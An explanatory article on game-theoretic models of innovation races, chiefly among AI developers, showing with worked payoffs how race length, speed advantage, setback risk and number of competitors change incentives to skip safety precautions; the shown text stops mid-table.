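# How the Length and Speed of an Innovation Race Change the Incentive to Cut Safety Corners

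## What a race with a safety choice is

In an innovation race, several developers work toward the same new technology, and the first to finish takes most of the reward. A developer can often go faster by skipping tests, reviews or other precautions, but this raises the risk that something goes badly wrong. Whether skipping them benefits the developer depends on how much speed it gains, how far off the finish is and how much it can earn before anyone finishes. Most recent work on the question concerns companies building artificial intelligence (AI), but the same structure would fit a race to develop a drug or an aircraft just as well.

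Suppose two firms are developing a new kind of battery, and a patent will give the whole market to whichever finishes first. Each must complete 30 development steps. A firm that tests its designs properly completes one step a month and finishes in 30 months, while a firm that skips the tests works 1.5 times as fast and finishes in 20. The patent is worth $60 million, and the firms split it if they tie. But an untested battery may catch fire, in which case the firm that built it loses everything it has earned from the project.

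Formal models reduce such a story to a few quantities. The $60 million is the *prize*, a one-off gain for whoever finishes first. The *speed advantage* is how many times faster unsafe development is than safe development, here 1.5. (In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a very similar game, in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half.) The *setback risk* is the probability that a developer that always skips safety loses all its earnings. In the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a developer that skips safety half the time runs half that risk.

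The firms may also sell early versions of the battery during the race. This *income along the way* is a fixed sum at each step. The firms share it in proportion to their speed, so a firm that skips tests would take 60 per cent of it against a careful rival. Han and colleagues also include a *detection probability*, which is the chance at each step that someone finds out about the unsafe work. If that happens, the firm that skipped tests earns nothing in that step.

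The setback risk is a single probability for the whole race, and it affects only the firm that took it. Other models use a *hazard rate*, the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year makes a probability of about 11 per cent, slightly less than 12 because each month's 1 per cent applies only if the earlier months have passed without disaster. The total probability grows for as long as the danger lasts, whereas the setback risk is the same in a race of 30 steps as in one of 3,000. In Gan's model, and in the one that Fudenberg and Koh present in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the disaster also strikes everybody, so one reckless developer can end everyone's profits. A careful battery firm may lose the race to a careless rival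 but isn't harmed by the rival's fires, whereas under a shared hazard it could lose everything without having skipped a test.

### Whose gain?

Whether skipping safety is worthwhile often depends on whether one considers a single developer, all the developers together, or society as a whole, including outsiders. The table gives each battery firm's expected earnings in millions of dollars per month of work, excluding income earned during the race.

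| Setback risk | Both test | One skips: the firm that skips | One skips: the firm that tests | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

If both firms test, each gets $30 million after 30 months, or $1 million a month. If only one firm skips testing, it wins $60 million after 20 months, or $3 million a month before allowing for the risk. The zeros in the table come from a simplification in Han and colleagues' model, in which the careful firm does not get the prize when its rival's battery fails. In a real market it sometimes would, so the table may somewhat understate the value of testing.

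With a setback risk of 50 per cent, a firm gains by skipping testing whatever its rival does. It earns 1.5 instead of 1.0 against a careful rival, and 0.75 instead of nothing against a careless one. Yet both firms would earn more if both tested, 1.0 each rather than 0.75. Testing is then the *collectively preferred* behaviour, meaning the one that gives developers the higher average payoff if all of them adopt it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that competition could lead AI companies into collective action problems, where each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the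 full range of human abilities. In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical size, they keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

With a setback risk of 20 per cent, the two battery firms face no such conflict. Each gets 1.2 if both skip the tests and only 1.0 if both run them. This advantage comes entirely from saving time. Each firm's expected takings are lower when both skip ($24 million against $30 million), but they arrive ten months sooner, and the firm can then move on to something else. A firm that put no value on those ten months would never prefer that both skip the tests in this example.

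These figures leave out harm to people outside the firms, such as those whose houses burn down. Suppose each setback did $20 million of such harm. If both firms skip the tests, each with a 20 per cent risk of a setback, the expected harm is $8 million over the race, or $0.4 million a month, which equals the two firms' combined gain from skipping. If the harm were any larger, it would outweigh that gain, and society would be better off with the tests. Customers would benefit from skipping, though, because they would get the battery ten months earlier.

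The developers' joint interest differs from society's. Han and colleagues use "social welfare" to mean the average payoff across the population of developers. Gan compares racing AI companies with a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, but says this is not the social optimum because it leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the companies' own stakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also weighed the losses to society.

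Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make firms deploy AI too early even when the developers' joint interest matches society's. They also found the opposite distortion, in which firms delay entering the market to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves.

### Two ways to predict what developers do

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Modellers who use the idea assume that developers understand the game and choose their best replies to one another. With a setback risk of 50 per cent, the battery race has only one such equilibrium, in which both firms skip. Fudenberg and Koh also require that neither firm can gain from deviating after any possible course of the race so far, which rules out threats that a firm would not carry out. Players can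 reach an equilibrium gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes a ratchet in which each team repeatedly lowers its safety a little in response to the others, until no team wants to move again.

In *selection by imitation*, developers tend to copy others who earn more, without looking ahead. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on contests between animals. Payoff replaces biological fitness, and copying replaces breeding. In the calculations of Han and colleagues, 100 developers race in pairs. Copying is more likely when the gap in earnings is wider, and developers occasionally try another behaviour at random. The *selected behaviour* is the one that spreads. How well a behaviour does depends on how common it already is, as Han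 (2022) stresses in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. For example, skipping tests is lucrative among careful firms but much less so among firms that also skip them.

The two methods can give different results, as the row for 70 per cent shows. If both battery firms test, each gets 1.0, and a firm that switched to skipping would get only 0.9, so universal testing is a Nash equilibrium. Universal skipping is also one, because a lone tester gets nothing. But in a large population where half the firms test, half skip, and each meets a random opponent, testers average 0.5 and skippers 0.675, so skipping spreads. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and only the prize at stake, universal testing becomes a Nash equilibrium once the setback risk passes 67 per cent, but imitation favours it only above 78 per cent. The range of risk in which the selected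 behaviour differs from the collectively preferred one is the *dilemma zone*. Setback risks of 50 and 70 per cent both lie inside it.

The better method depends on the race. Imitation models suit firms that release one product after another, because imitation requires many contests and survivors worth copying. Equilibrium reasoning seems better for a single contest among a few companies that watch each other closely, though it assumes that executives have a good deal of foresight.

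### The two meanings of "early" and "late"

Han and colleagues divide races into an "early regime", where the win comes soon, and a "late regime", where it is far away. The names describe the length of the whole race, so a race that has just begun can be in the late regime. "Short race" and "long race" would be plainer names. A race's regime depends on how the prize, divided by the number of steps needed to win at safe speed, compares with the income from each step. In their examples, the prize is 10,000 and the market pays 4 per step. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the income. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per step and hardly matters.

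The model of Han and colleagues is of little use for studying how incentives change during a race, because each developer in it follows one rule from start to finish. It always plays safe, always skips safety, or starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. None of these rules depends on how many steps remain. A developer free to reconsider might well change its choice near the end of a long race, when its incentives resemble those in a short one. Fifty steps before the end of the million-step race, the prize amounts to 200 for each remaining step, while the income along the way is still 4 per step.

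The stage of a race may matter. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, and also when their opponent had just chosen it. The danger may also vary over the course of a race. Gan models an 18-month stretch of AI development at full speed and assumes, rather than derives, that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Bostrom (2026) examines the best time to launch a superintelligent AI from the standpoint of the people it would affect, and his advice differs by stage. Under many of the assumptions he tries, developers should move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

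### Origins

The economics of patent races took shape around 1980. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and soon afterwards Lee and Wilde, Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Reinganum studied how competition affects the effort and speed that firms put into research. In these models, a firm spends more money to go faster, and speed creates no safety risk. The usual conclusion was that rivals spend too much on research, at least where the winner takes everything and imitators gain nothing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) uses "hazard rate" to mean a firm's chance of making the discovery at a given moment, not a risk of harm. The paper also splits research into stages, so that a firm lagging behind can jump ahead.

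Models of innovation races began to include a safety choice when researchers applied them to AI. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each team chooses how far to skimp on precautions in order to finish first. Six years later, Han and colleagues added the number of steps in the race and the income earned along the way, which allowed them to compare short and long races. By 2026, the leaders of AI companies were talking about *pacing*, which means advancing capability no faster than safety knowledge advances. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September of that year for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh built their model to find out when profit-seeking firms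 would slow down in this way without a government making them.

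## How speed and the number of steps enter the payoffs

The battery race left out two things that matter to most developers: the cost of safety work and the sales that firms usually make before the race is over. *To Regulate or Not: A Social Dynamics Analysis of an Idealised AI Race*, which Han and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, includes both in its model. Their earlier preprint, which has "the race for AI supremacy" in its title, uses the same payoffs and thresholds.

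### One step of the race

At each step, a developer that plays safe bears a cost *c* and advances one unit, while one that plays unsafe bears no cost and advances *s* units, where *s* is the speed advantage. The two developers share the step's income *b* in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer is detected with probability *p_fo* and then receives nothing. In most of their examples, Han and colleagues set *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and *s* = 1.5. With a detection probability of 10 per cent, the payoffs for one step are as follows.

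| Developer | Rival | Payoff to the developer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | π₁₁ = b/2 − c | 1.00 |
| Safe | Unsafe | π₁₂ = (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c | 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Safe | π₂₁ = (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | 2.16 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | π₂₂ = (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 | 1.98 |

Two safe developers split the 4 evenly and each pay 1 for safety, which leaves them 1 each. A safe developer facing an unsafe one makes only 1 of every 2.5 units of progress, so it normally earns 1.6. One time in ten, however, detection removes the rival's product from the market and the safe developer earns the whole 4. It therefore earns 1.84 on average, or 0.84 after paying for safety. The unsafe developer earns 2.4 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.16.

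When both developers are unsafe, each sells only if it escapes detection. It gets half the market if its rival also escapes and all of it if its rival is caught. Detection therefore reduces the pair's combined payoff only when both are caught in the same step, because otherwise one developer's lost sales go to the other. With a 10 per cent detection probability, both are caught in one step in a hundred on average. That probability lowers the payoff per step by 0.24 for an unsafe developer with a careful rival, but by only 0.02 for one whose rival is also unsafe.

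Unsafe play pays more in a single step whatever the rival does, and each developer gets more if both are unsafe (1.98) than if both are safe (1). Fernández Domingos and Han, who used the same payoffs without detection in their experiment (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2), classify the step as a game of *Deadlock*. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better if both cooperated. With these payoffs, detection alone would make safe play the better choice if its probability passed 43 per cent against an unsafe rival or 58 per cent against a safe one. At a probability of 10 per cent, any reason for a developer to be careful has to come from the risk of a setback.

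### From one step to the whole race

A safe developer needs *W* steps to finish the work, while an unsafe one needs *W*/*s*. Han and colleagues compare developers by what they earn per step.

In a race of 100 steps for a prize *B* of 10,000, two safe developers finish together and get 5,000 each, which is 50 per step, or *B*/2*W*. Income of 1 per step brings their average to 51. Two unsafe developers also get 5,000 each, but after only 67 steps, so the prize comes to 75 per step, or *sB*/2*W*. Income brings their average to 76.98. If only one developer is unsafe, it wins the full 10,000 in 67 steps, which is 150 per step, plus income of 2.16. Its safe rival gets no prize and has only its income of 0.84 per step.

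An unsafe developer who suffers a setback loses both the prize and the income, so the last calculation multiplies the developer's total earnings by 1 − *p_r*, where *p_r* is the setback risk.

| Average payoff per step | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/2W + π₁₁ | π₁₂ |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π₂₁) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + π₂₂) |

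The battery firms' earnings are a special case, with a prize of 60, 30 steps, no income and no cost of testing.

In these formulas, a fast developer wins the whole prize against a slower rival and gets it sooner. Against an equally fast rival, speed only brings the prize sooner, which has value only because the model counts earnings per step. In total, each of two unsafe developers earns about 5,132 over the 100-step race, hardly more than the 5,100 that each of two safe ones earns. If developers cared about total earnings, a setback risk of less than 1 per cent would be enough to make them prefer that both play safe, compared with 34 per cent when earnings are counted per step. The per-step average suits a firm that can enter another equally lucrative race as soon as this one ends. It is much harder to defend for a prize that comes only once, such as lasting control of an industry.

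The experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han shows how much this choice matters. In their game, chance decides how many rounds a race lasts, so playing faster helps a participant win but does not end the race earlier. They also add up total earnings. With a prize of 100 and an average of nine rounds, two safe players expect to earn 59 each and two unsafe players 68 each, before accounting for the risk of a setback. The pair does better by playing safe once that risk exceeds 13 per cent. With the same prize, length and payoffs, the per-step formula gives a threshold of 37 per cent.

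*W* also differs between the two versions of the model. In the preprint, it is a fixed number of steps. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes the published model as a game that repeats with a certain probability and lasts *W* rounds on average. A companion paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), gives *W* = 1/(1 − ω), where ω is the probability that another round follows. A race that averages 100 rounds therefore has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

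The difference doesn't change the payoffs, but it affects how one should interpret them. If the chance of finishing is the same after every round, a developer that has already worked for 50 rounds still expects another 100, so there is no final stretch in which it might change its behaviour. That makes it more reasonable to assume that developers follow one rule throughout, but it also excludes any race in which they can see the finish approaching.

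### The three strategies

The three rules in the model are *always safe*, *always unsafe* and *conditionally safe*. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move, a strategy known elsewhere as tit for tat. It never has cause to retaliate against a rival that is always safe or conditionally safe, so it earns exactly what an always-safe developer would. Against an always-unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind at the start and never catches up, so it loses the prize. Its earnings along the way matter mainly in long races.

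Tit for tat is known for doing well in repeated games, where a player can punish a cheat and then carry on as before. In a race, the cheat has already taken the lead by the time the other player can punish it. Han and colleagues note that when the prize outweighs the other payoffs, adding this conditional strategy does not make development safer.

Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth rule to these three, which is to play unsafe in the first round and then copy the rival. Against an always-safe rival, a developer using this rule stays half a step ahead and wins with almost no risk. Once the rule is available in their game, "always safe" is not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three levels of setback risk they tried. At the highest level, 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be conditionally safe, so all developers play safe but would respond in kind to an unsafe move.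 Results about "always safe" therefore depend partly on whether the model includes a rival that skips safety only briefly.

### How one strategy takes over

In Han and colleagues' population of 100 developers, one developer at a time compares its average earnings with those of another chosen at random. It adopts the other's rule with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other developer earns and β measures how strongly earnings guide the choice. This is the Fermi function of statistical mechanics, which Traulsen, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, applied to imitation, with a "temperature of selection" to represent noise. When β is 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent, and someone who earns 1 more with a probability of 52 per cent. It will sometimes copy a rule that does worse than its own.

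If developers rarely try a rule at random, the population usually settles on one rule before anyone tries another. When one developer then tries a different rule, that rule either disappears or eventually spreads to all the others. The chance that it spreads to all of them is its *fixation probability*, which would be 1 in 100 if the two rules had the same payoff.

The useful comparison is between two fixation probabilities, that of a lone A among Bs and that of a lone B among As. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive their ratio by going through every possible number of A players, from one to all but one. At each number they take the odds that A loses a follower rather than gaining one, and they multiply these odds together. Under the copying rule above, each of the odds is e^(−β × A's lead in earnings), so multiplying them amounts to adding up A's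 lead across all the possible mixtures. In a large population, the sum favours A when

π(A against A) + π(A against B) > π(B against A) + π(B against B).

A is then *risk-dominant* over B, meaning that it takes over a population of Bs more easily than B takes over a population of As. The condition also means that A earns more on average than B when half the population uses each rule. This comparison favoured skipping tests in the battery example at a setback risk of 70 per cent. For a population of exactly 100, the resulting thresholds shift by less than half a percentage point.

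The term "risk-dominant" comes from games in which players want to match each other's choice but cannot be sure what the other will do. The "risk" is this uncertainty, not the chance of a setback. Traulsen and Hauert explain that with an unreliable opponent, it makes sense to avoid large losses as well as to aim for the highest payoff. In an innovation race, always skipping safety can be the risk-dominant strategy.

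With a setback risk of 60 per cent, an always-safe developer's two payoffs in the 100-step race add up to 51 + 0.84 = 51.84. An always-unsafe developer's add up to 0.4 × (152.16 + 76.98) = 91.66, so unsafe development spreads. If the race takes a million steps with the same prize and risk, the sums are 1.85 for safe and 1.67 for unsafe, so safe development has a slight advantage.

Safety has only a slight edge in the million-step race. With β at 0.1 and only these two rules, the population is safe about 71 per cent of the time in that race, whereas it is almost always unsafe in the 100-step race. Earnings per step are so small in the long race that each decision to copy is nearly random. "Selected" is therefore a much weaker prediction there, unless developers respond to smaller differences in earnings when the stakes per step are lower.

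### The thresholds for races of different length

Safety is collectively preferred when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which means that

B/2W + π₁₁ > (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + π₂₂).

Multiplying both sides by 2*W* and solving for the setback risk gives the exact condition:

p_r > 1 − (B + 2Wπ₁₁) / (sB + 2Wπ₂₂).

Putting the average payoffs into the formula for risk dominance gives the condition for always safe to spread at the expense of always unsafe:

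p_r > 1 − (B + 2W(π₁₁ + π₁₂)) / (3sB + 2W(π₂₁ + π₂₂)).

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer gets a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, or three halves in total, while a safe developer gets half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. The table applies both formulas to a prize of 10,000 and the step payoffs above.

| Steps (W) | Prize per step (B/W) | Both safe: earnings per step | Both unsafe: earnings per step, before risk | Safety collectively preferred if risk exceeds | Always safe selected if risk exceeds |
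|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 51.00 | 76.98 | 34% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.73 | 45% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 49% | 56% |

As the race gets longer, the dilemma zone between the last two columns shrinks from more than 40 percentage points to fewer than 10. (Conditionally safe developers are missing from this comparison, and in long races they can hold off unsafe ones at a much lower risk.)

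The zone shrinks from both ends, for different reasons. The selection threshold falls because losing matters less when a slow developer gets none of the prize but still gets a share of each step's income. Summed over the two kinds of rival, and before accounting for risk, an unsafe developer's prize winnings are 4.5 times those of a safe one, but its income is only 2.25 times as high.

The collective threshold rises with the length of the race because safety is costly. Two developers who skip safety reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, but they also earn nearly twice as much per step, since safety work uses up half of a careful developer's share of the market. If safety cost less than 0.68 per step instead of 1, the collective threshold would fall as the race grew longer. If it cost nothing, two developers in the million-step race would prefer to play safe however small the setback risk. Han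 and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to obtain, and their safety cost of *c* = 1 is illustrative. The claim that a longer race strengthens the developers' joint case for taking risks needs evidence that safety is expensive relative to what they earn along the way.

The starting point matters more in a short race. In the 100-step race, at any setback risk from 66 to 99 per cent, a lone deviator does worse than the other developers, whether they are all safe or all unsafe. At 70 per cent, for example, one unsafe developer among careful ones averages about 46 per step, compared with 51 for the others. A careful industry could stay careful for a long time at that level of risk, even though the imitation model eventually favours unsafe development. In the million-step race, the corresponding range is only 54 to 58 per cent, so the starting point hardly matters.

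Adding competitors also changes the payoffs, because each safe developer bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets a smaller share of the market. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, four safe developers would make no profit before the finish. Han and colleagues raise the market to 6 per step in some of their examples with five developers. In the model for groups of any size, they also assume that detection catches either all the unsafe developers or none. With a market of 6 and a detection probability of 10 per cent, the collective threshold in a million-step race is 26 per cent for two developers and 81 per cent for five. In a 100-step race it rises only from 33 to 35 per cent, because the prize is many times the total cost of everyone's precautions.

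The number of steps affects all these formulas only through how the prize per step, *B*/*W*, compares with *b*. A million-step race for a prize of 100 million has the same thresholds as a 100-step race for a prize of 10,000. With the payoffs in the table, the prize and the income carry equal weight in the two-developer collective threshold at about 3,800 steps, where the prize is worth 2.6 per step, compared with a market of 4. The prize has more than 90 per cent of the weight below roughly 400 steps, and the income has more than 90 per cent above roughly 34,000. Both terms matter between those lengths, including in the 10,000-step race.

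## Short races: when the prize outweighs the income along the way

In the 100-step race, where the prize is worth 100 per step, leaving the income and the cost of safety out of the formulas moves both thresholds by less than one percentage point. It also makes the formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### The two boundaries

With only the prize at stake, *B* cancels out of the exact condition for safety to be collectively preferred, which leaves

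p_r > 1 − 1/s.

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the boundary is 33 per cent.

In the same way, the condition for always safe to spread becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The boundary is 78 per cent for a speed advantage of 1.5. Han and colleagues find the same boundary for conditionally safe developers, who also lose the prize to an unsafe rival.

### The three zones

The boundaries divide the levels of risk into three zones, which Han and colleagues call the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. The table gives one example from each, for the 100-step race with a speed advantage of 1.5.

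| Setback risk | Zone | Earnings per step if all are safe | Earnings per step if all are unsafe | Selected behaviour | Effect of a rule that makes everyone safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Innovation | 50 | 60 | Unsafe | Developers lose 10 |
| 60% | Dilemma | 50 | 30 | Unsafe | Developers gain 20 |
| 90% | Compliance | 50 | 7.5 | Safe | None |

In the innovation zone, developers skip safety and are better off for it, at least if one ignores harm to outsiders. This zone, where the risk is low and the speed advantage is large, produces the highest average payoffs in the model. A rule that forced developers to play safe would eliminate those gains.

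The same rule would help in the dilemma zone, but how much depends on the risk. At a risk of 34 per cent, unsafe developers earn 49.5 per step, so the rule would add almost nothing to their earnings. Just below 78 per cent, they earn about 17, a third of what they would earn by playing safe, yet imitation still favours skipping safety. Above 78 per cent, imitation favours safety and average earnings return to 50.

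In the compliance zone, developers end up acting safely without a rule. Han and colleagues still see some use for encouragement here, because developers who are experimenting may be slow to copy the behaviour that earns most.

To change behaviour in a short race, a rule would also have to slow unsafe developers down or threaten their claim to the prize. Detection has little effect because an unsafe developer loses only its income for that step. Even if inspectors caught every unsafe developer at every step, the exact boundaries in the 100-step race would fall only from 34 to 32 per cent and from 77 to 76 per cent. An unsafe developer would give up about 2 per step in sales while still racing for a prize worth 150 per step against a safe rival. Han and colleagues also tried a penalty that removed a developer's income for many steps after detection, and the short-race results did not change.

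### How much speed the shortcut buys

Both boundaries rise with the speed advantage, but the lower one rises faster.

| Speed advantage (s) | Safety collectively preferred above | Safety selected above | Width of the dilemma zone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 61 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 73% | 53 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 44 |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 22 |
| 5 | 80% | 93% | 13 |

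The width of the dilemma zone is 2/(3*s*), so it is widest when skipping safety saves hardly any time. As *s* approaches 1, the zone covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 67 per cent. A developer that finishes one day ahead of its rival still takes the whole prize, so the private reward for skipping safety is large even when the speed advantage is tiny. But if both developers skip it, they gain almost nothing from finishing a day sooner.

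A larger speed advantage narrows the dilemma zone without making development safer. As *s* rises from 1.1 to 5, the compliance zone shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7 and the innovation zone grows from 9 to 80. At a fixed setback risk of 70 per cent, developers play safe when *s* is 1.1, face a dilemma when it is between about 1.11 and 3.33, and are jointly better off skipping safety when it is higher. Han and colleagues suggest controlling development speed in short races, but a modest reduction could move an industry from the innovation zone into the dilemma zone, as cutting *s* from 4 to 2 would at a risk of 70 per cent.

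These boundaries assume that any developer may race against any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races in which developers compete only with their neighbours in a network, for speed advantages from 1 to 5. On a square grid, where each developer had four neighbours, the results were nearly the same as when any developer could race any other. In scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development was much less common at almost all combinations of speed and risk. The upper boundary of 1 − 1/(3*s*) may therefore overstate how high the risk must be before developers in an unevenly connected industry choose safety. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by focusing on a few of its members.

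### More than two developers

Adding competitors leaves the lower boundary unchanged because the number of developers, *N*, cancels out. If all developers play safe, each gets 1/*N* of the prize after *W* steps. If they all skip safety, each gets the same share *s* times as fast, but only with probability 1 − *p_r*.

It does not cancel out of the upper boundary. A safe developer receives a share only if every one of its rivals is also safe, and that share is 1/*N*. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. While a behaviour spreads through a large population, a developer meets every possible mixture of rivals equally often on average, so one adds up these shares. Their sum is *H_N* = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*, and safety spreads when 1/*N* > (1 − *p_r*)*sH_N*, or

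p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

*N* × *H_N* is 3 with two developers, which gives the earlier formula, and about 11.4 with five. The table also gives the threshold 1 − 1/(*Ns*), above which a lone developer in a careful group would lose by skipping safety. All figures are for a speed advantage of 1.5.

| Developers in the race | Safety collectively preferred above | A careful group resists a lone corner-cutter above | Safety selected above |
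|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

The compliance zone shrinks as more teams join the race, but with five developers it still covers the top 6 percentage points, and it vanishes completely only as the number of developers grows without limit. Han and colleagues describe it as disappearing when more teams join.

One corner-cutter is enough to produce this result because it takes the prize from all the careful developers. If nine developers in ten are careful, a careful developer with one rival has a 90 per cent chance of facing no corner-cutter. With four rivals, the chance is 66 per cent. If only half are careful, the chances fall to 50 and 6 per cent. The incentive to cut corners also grows with the size of the group. In an otherwise careful group of five, a developer that skips safety gets five times its usual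 share of the prize in two thirds of the time, or 7.5 times as much per step.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play a version of this game. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the models were answering prompts instead of copying whichever player earned most, and Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

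A more serious doubt is whether the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI and collective behaviour, notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although AI development need not take that form. It says AI markets are often closer to "winner-takes-most", and mentions proposals such as the Windfall Clause, under which companies would share extraordinary AI profits more widely. If the loser of a two-developer race received 20 per cent of the prize when it finished, the upper boundary would fall from 78 to 64 per cent. The lower boundary would stay at 33 per cent, because two developers who behave alike split the prize evenly anyway.

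In the model, a careful developer also gets nothing when its faster rival suffers a setback. If the prize instead passes to a rival that has had no setback, and unsafe developers' setbacks are independent of one another, the dilemma zone for two developers with a speed advantage of 1.5 shrinks from 33–78 per cent to 58–59 per cent. With five developers, both boundaries are close to 80 per cent. A careful developer now profits from its rival's failure, and a group of unsafe developers loses the prize only if all of them fail. The zone does not close at every speed. With two developers and a speed advantage of 1.1, it shrinks from 9–70 per cent to 30–49 per cent.

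So the case for regulating a short race depends heavily on what happens after the leader fails. If customers can switch to a more careful competitor, as they can when a battery maker recalls its product, the narrower zone is the better estimate. The original zone is better if the winner shuts out its rivals before the fault appears, or if an accident puts customers off the whole technology.

### Setbacks that also hit rivals

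Han and colleagues tested what happens when a careful developer loses part of its earnings because its unsafe rival has a setback. Even if the careful developer loses all its earnings, neither short-race boundary moves. It had already lost the prize to its faster rival, so the setback can take only its income along the way, which is 0.84 per step in the 100-step race. The same holds for larger groups.

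However, this extension leaves the payoffs of two unsafe developers unchanged. Each still keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p_r*, as if the other's recklessness did not endanger it. If either developer's setback ruined both, and the two setbacks were independent, each would keep its winnings only with probability (1 − *p_r*)². Safety would then be collectively preferred when *p_r* is above 18 per cent instead of 33, and selected above 71 per cent instead of 78. In a group of five, it would be collectively preferred above 8 per cent. The finding that shared setbacks make almost no difference therefore applies only if reckless developers endanger careful ones but not each other.

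### Is haste good for the developers?

According to the lower boundary, two developers with a speed advantage of 1.5 should both accept a setback risk of up to 33 per cent, which is a lot of risk for finishing in two thirds of the time. The figure depends on averaging earnings over the steps of the race, and other ways of valuing the prize give very different answers. The calculations below, which are not in Han and colleagues' paper, keep its prize-only race between two developers and change only how the developers value the prize.

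If developers care only about the total they win, a pair gains nothing by rushing, so safety is collectively preferred at any risk above zero. Summed over both kinds of rival, safe play wins *B*/2 and unsafe play wins (1 − *p_r*) × 3*B*/2. These are equal when *p_r* is 2/3, which is the upper boundary. Neither result depends on the size of the speed advantage, because only finishing first matters.

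Total earnings also count in the game designed by Fernández Domingos and Han, so it provides a check. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, universal safety is a Nash equilibrium above a setback risk of 51.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when only the prize counts. The upper boundary, calculated from the same game's payoffs, is 66 per cent, close to the predicted 67. When Fernández Domingos and Han also allowed conditional strategies, their simulated population switched to conditionally safe play at a risk of about 60 per cent.

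Most firms do care when they are paid, though. The usual way to allow for this is to discount later payments at a yearly rate ρ. If a safe race lasts *T* years, an unsafe one lasts *T*/*s*, and skipping safety brings the prize forward by *T*(1 − 1/*s*) years. Two safe developers receive (*B*/2)e^(−ρT) each in today's value, and two unsafe ones (1 − *p_r*)(*B*/2)e^(−ρT/s). Safety is collectively preferred when

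p_r > 1 − e^(−ρT(1 − 1/s)),

and selected when

p_r > 1 − (1/3)e^(−ρT(1 − 1/s)).

In a three-year race with a speed advantage of 1.5, skipping safety saves one year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a year's delay lowers the value of the prize by about 5 per cent, so skipping safety is worthwhile only if the risk of a setback is no more than about 5 per cent. The table compares the three ways of counting for the same speed advantage.

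| How developers value the prize | Safety collectively preferred above | Safety selected above |
|---|---|---|
| Average per step | 33% | 78% |
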